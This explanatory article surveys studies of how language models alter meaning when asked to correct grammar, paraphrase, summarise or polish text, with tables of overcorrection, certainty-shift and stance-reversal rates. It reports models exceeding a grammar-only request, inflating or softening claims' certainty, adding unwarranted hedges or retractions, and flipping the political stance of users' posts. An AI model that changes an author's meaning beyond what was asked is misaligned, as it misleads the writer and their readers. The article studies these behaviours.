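| Claude Haiku | 0.320 | 0.189 | 0.570 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.375 | 0.252 | 0.576 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.479 | 0.284 | 0.616 |

Leaving out the comments reduced the divergence by 33% to 41%. The embeddings differ even more. Without comments, grammar edits moved the essays by 0.039 for Gemini and 0.051 for GPT-5 mini, while similar-length rewrites moved them by 0.347 and 0.240.

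Models asked only to correct grammar don't change an essay's meaning much. The large shifts appeared when the researchers added comments about content or asked for more than grammar. On their project page, Abdulhai and colleagues write that models make larger semantic shifts than people "even when prompted only to introduce grammar edits", but they don't mention the comments there. Without the comments, even the models' vocabulary changes are no larger than the students' own.

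But the students were revising whole arguments, and some added paragraphs. Correcting the grammar of essays by university students, 69 of them native speakers, should take far fewer changes. The models probably over-edited even without the comments.

We still don't know whether the grammar edits also changed any claims. Deleting "perhaps" from a page can change a claim, but it barely affects the vocabulary count or the embedding. To find out, someone would have to compare all 258 edits (86 essays, each edited by three models) with the original drafts and count the changed claims. The researchers report no such count.

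### Three grammar edits up close

The grammar edit that reversed a student's comparison of perks and cons is the paper's most striking example, but it also contains an addition that is easier to miss. The student predicted "lingering tension" while self-driving cars were being introduced, and Claude Haiku wrote that the tension would "last until production costs are reduced". The student's passage, as printed in the paper, does not mention production costs.

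The appendix also prints GPT-5 mini's grammar edits of three complete essays. One student was firmly against self-driving cars. The draft had a few real errors, such as a sentence that began without a capital letter and the phrase "time and energy is". The model went well beyond them:

| Student's draft | Grammar edit | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in several states are "proving" that the cars create more danger than their convenience is worth. | The trials "suggest" that the cars "may" do so. | Certainty shift |
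| The cars "will be" more of a hindrance than a help. | They are "likely to be" so "in the near term". | Certainty shift, and a new time limit |
| Society should improve ordinary cars and educate drivers. | Society should do this "while continuing cautious, well-regulated testing" of self-driving cars. | Addition that shifts the stance |

In the edited essay, the author is still sceptical but now wants the testing to continue. No error in the draft required any of these changes.

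Another student broadly favoured the cars and mentioned two drawbacks, that the technology was unfinished and that it was expensive. The grammar edit added worries about software failures, hacking, legal liability and lost jobs. It also replaced the student's hope that traffic incidents "could eventually cease" with a weaker prediction that crashes would become fewer and less severe. The remaining essay, whose author later turned against the cars, kept its position. But the model called one argument for the cars "strong", which the student hadn't done, and added a closing sentence about risks and uncertainties.

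Abdulhai and colleagues don't say whether the model saw the expert comments for these three samples, but its additions suggest that it did. The sceptical essay quotes a warning that hackers would take an interest in self-driving cars. GPT-5 mini added an explanation of what hackers could do right after the quotation, and the student's own second draft has a similar explanation in the same place. In the essay in favour, the student and the model both added objections that opponents might raise. In both essays, the student and the model seem to have been answering the same comments.

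The samples show that a model asked to correct grammar may still act on other material in the prompt. That could matter when someone pastes a draft into a chat with a reviewer's notes still attached. The samples probably overstate the risk for a user who pastes only the draft.

### When the model does the writing

The same paper also reports a much-quoted 68.9% rise in neutral essays. That figure comes from a separate experiment on writing with a model, so it doesn't measure what happens when a model edits a finished text.

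Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write alone and 55 to write with access to GPT-4o mini, which participants could use as they liked. The researchers classed 28 of those 55 as light users, including 12 who refused to let the model generate any of the essay. The other 27 relied on it heavily.

A model judge classified each finished essay as answering yes, answering no or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher, in relative terms, among heavy users than among people who wrote alone. If 20% of the essays written alone had been neutral, for example, the figure for heavy users would be about 34%. Heavy users also felt that their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, though both groups were about equally satisfied with their essays.

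Access to the model was assigned at random, but participants chose how much to use it. Those with no strong opinion about money may have been more willing to let the model write, in which case their essays would have been more neutral whatever the model did. Some participants also asked the model for balance. In one transcript, a participant asks for a subjective view to follow an objective one, then a passage giving the essence of both, then a conclusion.

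In a third part of the paper, peer reviews that a detector classified as machine-written gave slightly higher scores than reviews by people (4.43 against 4.13) and commented less often on clarity.

### How grammar researchers count needless edits

Researchers who build grammar correctors have long distinguished fluency corrections, which may rephrase a sentence so that it sounds natural, from minimal-edit corrections, which fix the errors and keep the writer's phrasing. Minimal edits suit a teacher who wants learners to see their own mistakes. Overcorrection means changing a passage that was already correct.

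To measure it, researchers compare the model's edits with those of a human annotator:

> precision = matching edits ÷ all edits the model made
>
> recall = matching edits ÷ all edits the annotator made
>
> F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall ÷ (0.25 × precision + recall)

F0.5 combines precision and recall but gives more weight to precision. Suppose a text contains ten errors. A cautious editor corrects six and changes nothing else, so precision is 1, recall is 0.6 and F0.5 is 0.88. A bolder editor corrects all ten but makes ten needless changes. Recall rises to 1, but precision falls to 0.5 and F0.5 to 0.56. With equal weighting, the two editors' scores would be much closer, at 0.75 and 0.67.

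Chat models asked only to correct grammar made unnecessary changes from the start. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (Karpo and Chernodub, 2026) cites two early evaluations that found systematic overcorrection: *Is ChatGPT a Highly Fluent Grammatical Error Correction System?* (Fang and colleagues, 2023) and *Analyzing the Performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in Grammatical Error Correction* (Coyne and colleagues, 2023). The models swapped synonyms, polished the style and rephrased correct clauses. In the study by Fang and colleagues, ChatGPT had a precision of 51.3% on one standard test and 34.6% on another, so nearly two thirds of its edits on the second test did not match the annotators'.

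### Seven models in 2026

In experiments published in September 2026, Karpo and Chernodub tested seven models, including the strongest that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offered at the time. They used mainly sentences from essays by learners of English. Their test is simpler than the essay experiment because the model receives only a sentence and an instruction, with no comments on the argument.

The researchers' plainest prompt, which is close to what an ordinary user might type, asks the model to fix all grammatical and spelling errors and to return the text unchanged if there are none. With this prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 had a precision of 57.6% on the development sentences, which the researchers used to compare prompts, meaning that more than two in five of its edits had no match in the annotator's version.

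A second prompt told the models to make "MINIMAL, PRECISE edits" and not to rewrite or paraphrase. With this prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 made fewer needless changes, which raised its precision to 70.2%, but it missed many more errors, and its recall fell from 51.1% to 30.7%. Its F0.5 score hardly changed, while the other six models' scores rose by between 1.1 and 10.9 points.

The researchers then added worked examples, a list of 25 types of error, or both. The examples helped most models. The list helped Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but made the others slightly worse.

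They also found, unexpectedly, that most models edited less when they received many sentences at once. The next table compares sending one sentence per request with sending 120. "Words changed" is the edit distance in words as a percentage of the text, and "errors fixed" is recall.

| Model | Words changed, 1 at a time | Words changed, 120 at a time | Errors fixed, 1 at a time | Errors fixed, 120 at a time |
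|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6.0% | 1.6% | 32.8% | 11.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 7.9% | 5.8% | 44.2% | 37.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.0% | 6.5% | 36.5% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.5% | 9.8% | 53.1% | 53.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | 5.8% | 48.4% | 38.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.1% | 5.6% | 41.3% | 38.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.9% | 6.0% | 52.5% | 37.8% |

Five of the seven models edited less and fixed fewer errors when given larger batches. Their precision rose because needless edits fell proportionally more than useful ones. The other two, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, changed slightly more words in the largest batches.

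Karpo and Chernodub conjecture, but did not test, that a model has limited attention to spread over its input, so it concentrates on the obvious errors when it has more sentences to process. Their batches were numbered lists of unrelated sentences, so the result doesn't show that pasting in a whole essay would prevent overcorrection.

The best result came from combining batches with a prompt tuned for Google's models through repeated trials. The final version lists in plain language what to fix and what to leave alone, and includes an example that needs no edit. On the main test, it raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's precision from about 53% with the plain prompt to 82.3%. The model's F0.5 was 78.32 out of 100, compared with 78.70 for the best single model trained specially for the task.

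This is a large improvement on 2023, but about 18% of the edits still had no match and, judging by the scores, the model missed roughly a third of the errors. Few users would write such a prompt, so the precision of about 53% is probably a better guide to what they get from a simple request, at least for text by learners. The researchers ran each test only once, and the models may have seen some of the test material during training.

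#### Overcorrection and meaning

An edit that doesn't match the annotator's may be a harmless synonym or a valid correction that the annotator didn't choose. F0.5 counts a change from "quickly" to "rapidly" the same way as a change from "may" to "will". Karpo and Chernodub did not ask people to judge the edits, so their figures measure over-editing but not changes in meaning.

An edit that matches the human correction can also change the meaning. In one example from the prompts, Alison goes to "his parents house", and the annotator changed "his" to "her". That is a sensible guess, since learners often confuse the two words, but Alison may have been visiting her boyfriend's parents. A model that makes the same change gets credit for a correct edit even if the writer meant "his".

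A careful human editor would ask the author. In these tests the model has to return a corrected sentence, so it can't ask.

### Dedicated writing tools

In *Quantifying the Risks of LLM- and Tool-assisted Rephrasing to Linguistic Diversity*, Wang and Spitz (2025) compared four dedicated writing assistants with six language models on 819 paragraphs, most of them written before 2010. They asked for rephrasing, which permits far more change than a grammar check. They accepted every suggestion from the writing assistants and took the first when there were several.

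With one embedding model, the average cosine similarity between original and rephrased paragraphs was 0.943 for the tools and 0.906 for the language models. Grammarly scored highest at 0.987, partly because it changed so few words. The tool Rephrase scored 0.892, below the language models' average, and GPT-4o mini scored 0.942, about the same as the average tool. With a second embedding model, the two groups scored almost the same, averaging 0.985 for the tools and 0.979 for the language models.

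Wang and Spitz conclude that language models shouldn't be a drop-in replacement for writing assistants. Their evidence about meaning is thin because it rests on cosine similarity, but their figures on length are more suggestive. The models consistently shortened the paragraphs, by as much as 24.8% for Aya-23, although nobody had asked them to. The researchers suspect that the models learned to condense from training on summarising tasks. Some of the missing words were surely padding, but a paragraph that loses a quarter of its length may well have lost some content too.

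## Do rewrites sound more certain than the source?

A paraphrase can keep the subject, names and numbers of a sentence and still make its author sound more certain. Belem and colleagues give an example from Claude Haiku 4.5. In the source, the culture of a medical specialty and the influence of peers "appears to be" significant in decisions about antibiotics. The paraphrase drops "appears" and presents both as definite and heavy influences.

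In experiments, models changed the expressed certainty of about half the scientific findings they paraphrased, and most models raised it more often than they lowered it. These figures include even slight differences in tone, and people often disagree about whether such differences exist. Some recent GPT models also weaken an author's claims, but mainly when the user asks for more than polishing.

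### Counting the shifts

Belem and colleagues start from an imaginary function c(x), the certainty that a text x expresses, on a scale from 0 to 1. The shift in certainty is then:

> δ = c(rewrite) − c(source)

The certainty distortion rate is the share of rewrites with a nonzero δ. It is the sum of an upward rate (δ above zero) and a downward rate (δ below zero). If 20 rewrites in 100 sound more certain than their sources and 10 sound less certain, the distortion rate is 30%.

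Scoring each text separately was too crude. An older classifier gave a finding with the word "suggested" a certainty of 0.997, so changing the word to "strongly support" could raise the score only to 0.999. The researchers therefore estimate δ directly with the blind pairwise judge described earlier, GPT-5.4 mini. Verdicts of "slightly" and "clearly" more certain both count as distortion.

The judge was first tested on sentences whose certainty had been deliberately changed. With an early version of its instructions, it detected 99 of 100 decreases and 91 of 100 increases. It also flagged a shift in 13 of 100 pairs that were meant to be equally certain, so some of the shifts it flags in real rewrites are probably false alarms.

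The researchers compared the judge with people. They showed 240 pairs of scientific sentences to 129 adults with university degrees. Each person rated 20 pairs, so about 11 people saw each pair. The researchers then correlated each person's ratings with the average of everyone else's. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average person scored 0.34 and the judge scored 0.47. The judge therefore predicts how readers as a group will react better than a typical individual does, at least for science, since the participants rated no radiology sentences.

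### Scientific findings and X-ray reports

The main experiment used 397 one-sentence scientific findings from fields such as biology, psychology and computer science. Five models paraphrased each finding and rewrote it as a journalist at *The New York Times* might. The same models paraphrased 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports and simplified them for patients. The researchers picked half of these sentences for their uncertain wording.

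This table gives the certainty distortion rate for each task:

| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news style | X-ray, paraphrase | X-ray, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% |

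When rewriting in news style, Claude Haiku and Gemini often used stock phrases from science reporting. For example, Claude Haiku changed "These studies provide evidence that" to "Scientists have discovered that". GPT-5.4 nano usually kept the source's verbs, which helps explain why fewer of its rewrites sounded more certain than the source.

Belem and colleagues suggest that the X-ray rates are lower because models were trained on many general scientific claims, and may repeat familiar wording, but have no information from training about an individual patient. A simpler explanation is that the prompts differed. For the scientific paraphrases, the researchers told the models to avoid copying phrases from the source, which practically forces a model to replace "may" or "suggests" with something else. The X-ray paraphrase prompt had no such rule, and in the simplification prompt the researchers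 told the models to preserve all clinical information and add no interpretations.

### How much do human writers exaggerate?

Someone who asks for a newspaper sentence has perhaps accepted that it will sound a little more confident, so sentences by journalists are a useful comparison. The 397 findings came with sentences from real news stories. The judge found a shift in certainty in 23.9% of those sentences, about half the rate of the most faithful model.

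This comparison probably favors the journalists. Belem and colleagues used only findings that people had rated as closely matching their news versions, which may have excluded the most exaggerated stories. The journalists also had whole papers and press releases, while the models were given a single sentence.

Other research on science news has found plenty of exaggeration. Belem and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that about 30% of findings become inflated on their way through the media. Much of this may start before a journalist is involved. *Same Change, Different Meaning* cites a 2014 study by Petroc Sumner and colleagues of news about correlational health research, which can show that two things occur together but not that one causes the other. When a university's press release overstated a causal claim, 81% of the news stories did too. When the release avoided the overstatement,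 the figure was 18%. (Sumner's evidence is itself correlational, so the press releases may not account for the whole difference.)

A language model that rewrites a press release could keep exaggeration already in it, add more, or do both. Belem and colleagues measured only what the model added.

### When readers disagree about certainty

Participants in the validation study agreed only weakly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The general public may agree even less, because participants had to pick the majority's answer in at least four of five practice examples to join the study.

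People disagree about whether some rewrites sound more certain than the source. In one source, for example, a strong social media presence "may be more important" to a fashion model than a contract with a top agency. In the rewrite, it "can matter more". The judge scored the rewrite as considerably more certain, but a reader could reasonably find the two equally certain.

Low agreement makes the judge's verdict on any one rewrite a weak guide to what a particular reader will think. It also makes the overall rates depend heavily on how large a difference must be to count. When Belem and colleagues counted only shifts that the judge called clear, the rates in news style fell from 44.3–75.3% to 4.3–15.6%. A figure like "75% of rewrites distort certainty" therefore means that a sensitive reader would notice some difference in three quarters of them, though the difference may be too small to mislead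 anyone.

The researchers repeated the measurements with a classifier trained on people's certainty ratings. It detected shifts in 24.7% to 36.0% of the scientific paraphrases, 28.7% to 41.8% of the news rewrites and 3.1% to 13.0% of the X-ray rewrites. These rates are lower partly because the classifier is poor at detecting increases in certainty, so they are probably underestimates.

The direction of the shifts depends less on the threshold. Among the clear shifts in news style, four of the five models still had 1.4 to 1.8 times as many increases as decreases. Random disagreement couldn't produce this pattern, because it would push as many verdicts up as down. But a judge that tended to rate rewrites as more certain could produce it. Nine of the judge's 13 false alarms in the early test were increases, though 13 cases are too few to establish a bias.

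### Which way the certainty moves

On the scientific tasks, Claude Haiku, Gemini and Qwen raised certainty 1.5, 1.7 and 2.0 times as often as they lowered it. GPT-5.4 nano and Llama raised and lowered it about equally often, with ratios of 0.9 and 1.0. On X-ray sentences, GPT-5.4 nano had the highest ratio of all, at 3.0, while Llama lowered certainty more often than it raised it, with a ratio of 0.6.

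Llama may look like an exception only because of the judge used. The alternative classifier labeled 11.8% of Llama's X-ray paraphrases as more certain than the source and only 1.2% as less certain.

Most models strengthened tentative findings more often than they weakened confident ones, which suggests that cautious source texts don't fully explain the upward tendency. A sentence full of words such as "may" and "possibly" has more room to become firmer than vaguer, but if models made random mistakes, they should weaken confident claims about as often as they strengthen tentative ones. To test this, Belem and colleagues ranked the findings by certainty and compared the bottom quarter with the top quarter. Every model except GPT-5.4 nano strengthened 50% to 75% of the least certain findings and weakened only 20% to 50% of the most certain. Claude Haiku and Gemini even strengthened about 20%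 of the most certain findings. For example, Gemini changed "We show" to "Our analysis proves" in a finding that a single meal had a lasting impact.

Shortening explains part of the effect, since shorter rewrites were more likely to sound more certain. But a model can also raise certainty without cutting words, for example by replacing "suggests" with "shows". Among news rewrites within one word of the source's length, several models still raised the certainty in about 45% to 55% of them.

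Belem and colleagues found little evidence that models strengthen the claims they agree with. They asked the models about each scientific claim, calculated how far the models supported or opposed it, and compared these beliefs with the size and direction of the shifts. The correlation was about −0.1, which is close to zero and slightly in the wrong direction. They also consider, but do not test, other explanations, such as the possibility that training on people's preferences rewards a decisive tone.

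### Larger models

The five models in the main experiment are mostly small or cheap. Belem and colleagues also tested larger or newer versions of three of these models on the two tasks with the highest distortion rates in each field. For each task, the upward and downward rates add up to the distortion rate.

| Model | News style: upward | News style: downward | X-ray paraphrase: upward | X-ray paraphrase: downward |
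|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 23.2% | 21.1% | 20.8% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 15.1% | 24.4% | 9.8% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 31.0% | 16.2% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.6% | 25.2% | 19.9% | 9.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1% | 26.7% | 11.4% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% | 24.0% | 17.4% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 48.6% | 26.7% | 14.8% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% | 19.6% | 15.5% | 3.1% |

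Larger Claude models changed the source's certainty less often in news-style rewrites, but Claude Opus 4.7 still changed it in more than half. GPT-5.4 changed it slightly more often than GPT-5.4 nano did (46.1% against 44.3%), but mostly in the opposite direction, lowering certainty about twice as often as raising it. When GPT-5.4 rewrote X-ray sentences, it mostly raised certainty.

GPT-5.4 mini judged all the rewrites, including its own, and might have been biased towards its own. The alternative classifier also gave it the lowest rate of the three GPT models, so this bias probably doesn't explain its result.

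### Whole documents

Because people rarely ask for help with a single sentence, Belem and colleagues also gave the models 500 academic abstracts from 2020 and the findings sections of 800 X-ray reports. The judge matched each claim or sentence in the original with its counterpart in the rewrite, set aside any that had no counterpart, and compared the rest.

In the abstracts, the models changed the certainty of 15.0% to 24.8% of the matched claims, and raised it 3.1 to 11.3 times as often as they lowered it. In the X-ray reports, they changed the certainty of only 2.0% to 5.0% of sentences. The upward tendency in the abstracts is much stronger than for single sentences, but this may be partly because the models had to summarise each abstract in one sentence as well as paraphrase it, and a one-sentence summary leaves little space for qualifications.

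The lower totals may mean that models introduce fewer shifts in longer texts, or that the judge misses more of them. The researchers haven't checked the document-level verdicts against independent human ratings, and in *Same Change, Different Meaning* several judges missed planted shifts when the surrounding prose had also changed.

### Paraphrasing a paraphrase

To see whether the shifts accumulate, Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase a sentence, then paraphrase its own paraphrase, and so on for five rounds. The judge compared each version with the original.

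With scientific findings, most shifts appeared in the first round and the rates then levelled off. With X-ray sentences, the upward rate kept rising. For Claude Haiku, it went from 20% after one round to 40% after five, while the downward rate stayed nearly flat. One sentence began as "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs). In later versions the effusions "may be present", and finally they "are present". A radiologist might well approve the first change because it is so small, but the last version presents as fact what was only a possibility in the original.

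The X-ray sentences contained about three times as many hedges as the scientific ones (4.84 per 100 words against 1.54), so there were more hedges for a rewrite to remove. That is a plausible reason for the difference, but the two sets of texts also differ in many other ways.

### Asking the model to keep the certainty

These shifts also occur without the randomness that models normally use to pick each token from the most likely candidates. When Belem and colleagues repeated the scientific tasks with greedy decoding, which always takes the single most likely token, the distortion rates rose by 9% to 20%, mostly because the models shifted toward greater certainty more often.

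Instructions worked better but did not eliminate the distortion. The researchers added three to the scientific prompts, one after another: to preserve the semantics of the text, not to hallucinate, and to "Preserve the degree of certainty in the original text." With all three, the average distortion rate fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news rewrites.

The first two instructions reduced the shifts, but rewrites still tended to sound more certain than the source. The third brought increases and decreases in certainty roughly into balance. With it, the judge rated 19.4% of paraphrases as more certain than the source and 20.7% as less certain. A researcher who checked only the average certainty might conclude that the problem was solved, even though the judge still found a shift in two out of five paraphrases. Some of those will be false alarms, but overstating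 one author's result doesn't correct the understatement of another's.

### Summaries that widen a claim

Summarising is a different task from rewriting, but it is relevant here because summaries often leave out the words that limit a claim. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) collected ten models' summaries of abstracts and articles, 4,900 in total, and looked for conclusions broader than those in the source.

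The study counted three kinds of broadening. A model might turn a result about particular participants into a claim about a whole category of people, change a past-tense result to the present tense, or turn a description into a recommendation. In one source, the diabetes drug dulaglutide outperformed a placebo at two specific weekly doses over 26 weeks. Llama 3.3 70B called it "an effective and safe treatment option" without mentioning dose or duration.

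A summary can hedge a claim and still make it too broad. Another of Llama's summaries begins with the suitably cautious "the study suggests" but then makes a general claim about which of two drugs is more effective. The judge used by Belem and colleagues might not flag a sentence like that, even though it leaves out the source's exact limits.

The next table shows how many of 100 medical abstracts, and how many of their summaries, contained a broad conclusion. The second column is for a prompt that included an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies.

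| Text | Simple prompt | Prompt asking for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | 20 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Asking for accuracy made the results worse for every model in the table except Claude. Peters and Chin-Yee can only guess at the reason. Their instruction didn't mention scope or certainty, whereas the most useful instruction in the rewriting study specified what to preserve. The two studies also found opposite effects of reducing randomness. In Peters and Chin-Yee's study, the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0, the least random setting, than at 0.7. In the rewriting study, greedy decoding, which also minimizes randomness, made certainty shifts more common. The studies tested different models on different tasks, so neither result supports a general rule about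 temperature.

For 100 full-length medical articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries with expert summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' conclusions were not significantly broader than those in the articles. The odds of a summary containing a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high for models as for experts. This is a demanding comparison, though, because experts writing for other doctors have less reason to exaggerate than a university press office does.

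The measure is also strict. Changing "was associated with" to "is associated with" counts as broadening, although many readers would consider it an ordinary way to report a result. Peters and Chin-Yee assessed only whether the source had drawn the broader conclusions, not whether the evidence justified them. The newest models they tested date from early 2025.

*Same Change, Different Meaning* also cites *Epistemic erosion* (Nnamdi and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that summaries and rewrites can change how much certainty clinical, legal and scientific texts express. That would extend the problem to law, where the difference between "may" and "must" can decide a case.

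### When models add doubt

If researchers edit their papers with models that remove hedges, published papers should contain fewer hedges. *SciZoom* (2026) found that words such as "may", "could" and "suggest" fell by 22.8% in machine-learning abstracts after language models arrived, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words. This is consistent with models removing hedges, but the field's writing habits may also have changed for other reasons.

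The newest evidence shows some models making claims sound less certain. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 77 paragraphs from computer science papers published before ChatGPT and asked for revisions that would hold up under peer review. They counted a claim as retracted if the model explicitly denied it or wrote that nobody had shown it. GPT-4o softened 15% of the claims and retracted 0.2%. GPT-6 Astra softened 38% and retracted 7.9%, and Claude Opus 5.5 softened 12% and retracted 0.4%.

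The wording of the request made a large difference. When Liao and colleagues asked only for polishing, none of the 12 models added more unsupported qualifications than the original writers had included. But when the prompt asked for a scientifically accurate paragraph and didn't mention reviewers, GPT-6 Astra still added about 80% as many as it did when asked to prepare for review.

This doesn't contradict the finding that paraphrases often sound firmer. Liao and colleagues were mainly looking for added caution, so a polished paragraph could pass their test and still contain a strengthened claim. They also worked with whole paragraphs and didn't tell the models to avoid the source's phrases.

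Weakening the claims was sometimes an improvement. Two doctoral students compared 58 claims in GPT-6 Astra's most defensive rewrites with the full papers. The model had changed 48 of the claims, and both students judged 28 of the changes warranted and 10 unnecessary. All four changes to claims that both students considered well supported were unnecessary. They also checked 60 added qualifications, most of them by GPT-6 Astra, and agreed that 36 were redundant, 16 were warranted and three were wrong. An author who asks for help with peer review may welcome the warranted changes, but has to check every change to find them.

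Two models acting as reviewers scored the defensive versions higher than the polished ones, and lowered their scores when the researchers removed only the unsupported qualifications. But four doctoral students who read GPT-6 Astra's rewrites found the defensive versions harder to follow, and rated the authors' certainty at 3.38 out of 5, compared with 4.35 for the polished versions.

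## Do rewrites move the author's position on contested questions?

A stance shift moves an author towards the other side of an argument, sometimes all the way across. This differs from a change in certainty, such as "may" becoming "will", which leaves the author on the same side. When researchers had models polish social media posts, the shifts mostly went in the same direction across models, for example towards feminism and away from atheism. The size of the shifts is less certain than their direction, because a program classified each post's position and may sometimes have counted politeness as agreement.

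### Polishing posts about politics

In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to improve people's Twitter (now X) posts on six topics, and to turn one-sentence arguments from the internet into posts on eight topics. Eight of the models were open-weight (anyone can download and run them) and came from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Ministral and GPT families. The ninth was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

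The models had a standing instruction to make posts "clear and concise while keeping the user's voice and meaning". The request was to improve the post, make it more engaging or write a more polished version. The researchers pooled the three requests, although "more engaging" gives a model more reason to make the language more heated than "more polished" does.

The stance score runs from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). Five programs, each using a different embedding model, compare a text with the average embedding of human-written texts labelled "in favour" and the average of those labelled "against". The closer the text is to the first average, the higher its score. The final score combines the five, giving more weight to the more accurate programs. The bias of a rewrite is then:

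> β = stance score of the rewrite − stance score of the source

This scorer classified 86.6% of the human-written posts correctly. The researchers used only those posts, up to 200 from each side of each topic, and requested 15 rewrites of each post.

The main analysis leaves out rewrites that reversed the author's position, since an author would be unlikely to publish one. In the remaining rewrites, Google's Gemma 3 12B moved the average post towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism, and the other models showed broadly similar patterns.

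The rewrites that reversed the author's position better show the size of the problem. In the first six rows of this table, the models improved existing posts. In the other eight, they wrote a post from someone's argument, which gave them more freedom.

| Topic | Gemma 3 12B, for to against | Gemma 3 12B, against to for | GPT-5.6 Luna, for to against | GPT-5.6 Luna, against to for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
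| Abortion | 1.7% | 16.6% | 0.9% | 5.6% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 6.4% | 56.7% | 0.6% | 14.9% |
| Atheism | 19.3% | 1.3% | 1.5% | 3.6% |
| Donald Trump | 7.9% | 7.7% | 2.7% | 3.6% |
| Feminism | 0.4% | 60.8% | 0.9% | 18.8% |
| Hillary Clinton | 0.7% | 11.7% | 0.5% | 2.3% |
| Abortion (from an argument) | 2.2% | 43.5% | 2.2% | 18.6% |
| Cloning | 2.6% | 8.4% | 3.8% | 4.0% |
| Death penalty | 21.8% | 0.3% | 11.2% | 1.6% |
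| Gun control | 0.2% | 31.6% | 0.6% | 20.8% |
| Marijuana legalisation | 1.3% | 26.0% | 1.2% | 14.8% |
| Minimum wage | 1.8% | 10.2% | 1.2% | 8.2% |
| Nuclear energy | 0.5% | 27.3% | 1.6% | 10.8% |
| School uniforms | 4.5% | 7.3% | 3.6% | 4.3% |

By this measure, Gemma turned three in five posts against feminism into posts in favour of it, and hardly ever did the reverse. GPT-5.6 Luna changed a post's side much less often, but its changes on feminism were just as one-sided. Across the nine models, 17% to 61% of rewrites of anti-feminist posts changed sides, compared with at most 4% of rewrites of feminist posts. All nine models turned posts for the death penalty into posts against it more often than the reverse, and all except GPT-5.6 Luna did the same with posts for atheism.

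Many shifts are milder. One feminist wrote, with some irony, that trying to make the world better "makes me ugly". Llama 3.1 8B changed this to "I'm proud to stand up for a world where everyone can thrive", which kept the author's feminism but made it sound more earnest. The score rose from 0.704 to 0.965.

At the other extreme, the same model clearly reversed an author's position. The original post cheered a woman on with the words "We all know #AbortionIsMurder". The rewrite praised her "courage & conviction" and ended with #ProChoice.

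### Politics, politeness or a scoring error?

The simplest explanation is that the models' own political leanings affect how they rewrite posts. Most of the shifts in the table are toward positions American liberals tend to favor. To test this explanation, Tsirtsis and colleagues asked each model for a statement on each topic and scored the statement's stance. Models tended to push posts in the direction of their own statements, but the correlation was only 0.41, so the statements account for about a sixth of the variation in bias.

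Some results don't fit a political leaning. The models' own statements were favourable to atheism, but their edits tended to shift posts against it. Gemma's edits also shifted posts, on average, in favour of both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump.

The models' tendency to write politely explains these cases better. Posts against a person or a movement are often rude, and a model that removes the rudeness can remove the opposition too. One author asked whether the country was "so desperate" that it would consider a woman over 60 for president. Qwen3 32B replaced the insult with a tribute to "the power of experience". Posts in favour of atheism often mock religion, so a more respectful version may sound religious. When one author called the crucifixion the start of the Dark Ages, Ministral added that it "became the cornerstone of hope for billions".

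Models also miss sarcasm. Another author wrote that ice was cracking in the summer, "SO ALARMING", and added the hashtag #climatechangehoax. Ministral treated the alarm as sincere and changed the hashtag to #ClimateAction.

Models also shift texts with no political content. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) found that when models improved personal stories, they changed the narrators' attitude to their own experience. Contractions disappeared, first-person words became rarer, and compressed, abstract interpretation replaced explicit reasoning. Some of the change in political posts may come from the same general style.

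A pull towards neutrality is a less convincing explanation, because it would make supporters of feminism sound less committed, and the feminist's text in the example above became more emphatic. Human readers noticed something similar in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026). In that study, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs on political questions, and three chat models produced alternative versions that the writers could edit. About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without being told that AI might be involved. On a 100-point scale, they rated the AI-assisted writers as 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident, but also 4.5 points friendlier and 3.7 points less angry.

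Those averages include paragraphs that a model wrote from nothing but a rating or a few notes. When the model had a full paragraph to rewrite, the average change across 20 rating scales was 4.8 points, compared with 10.5 when it had only a rating. The study also measured how extreme the writers seemed, and not whether the models moved them to the left or the right. (The rise in neutral essays among heavy users in the experiment on money and happiness went the opposite way, but those participants were composing essays with a model's help.)

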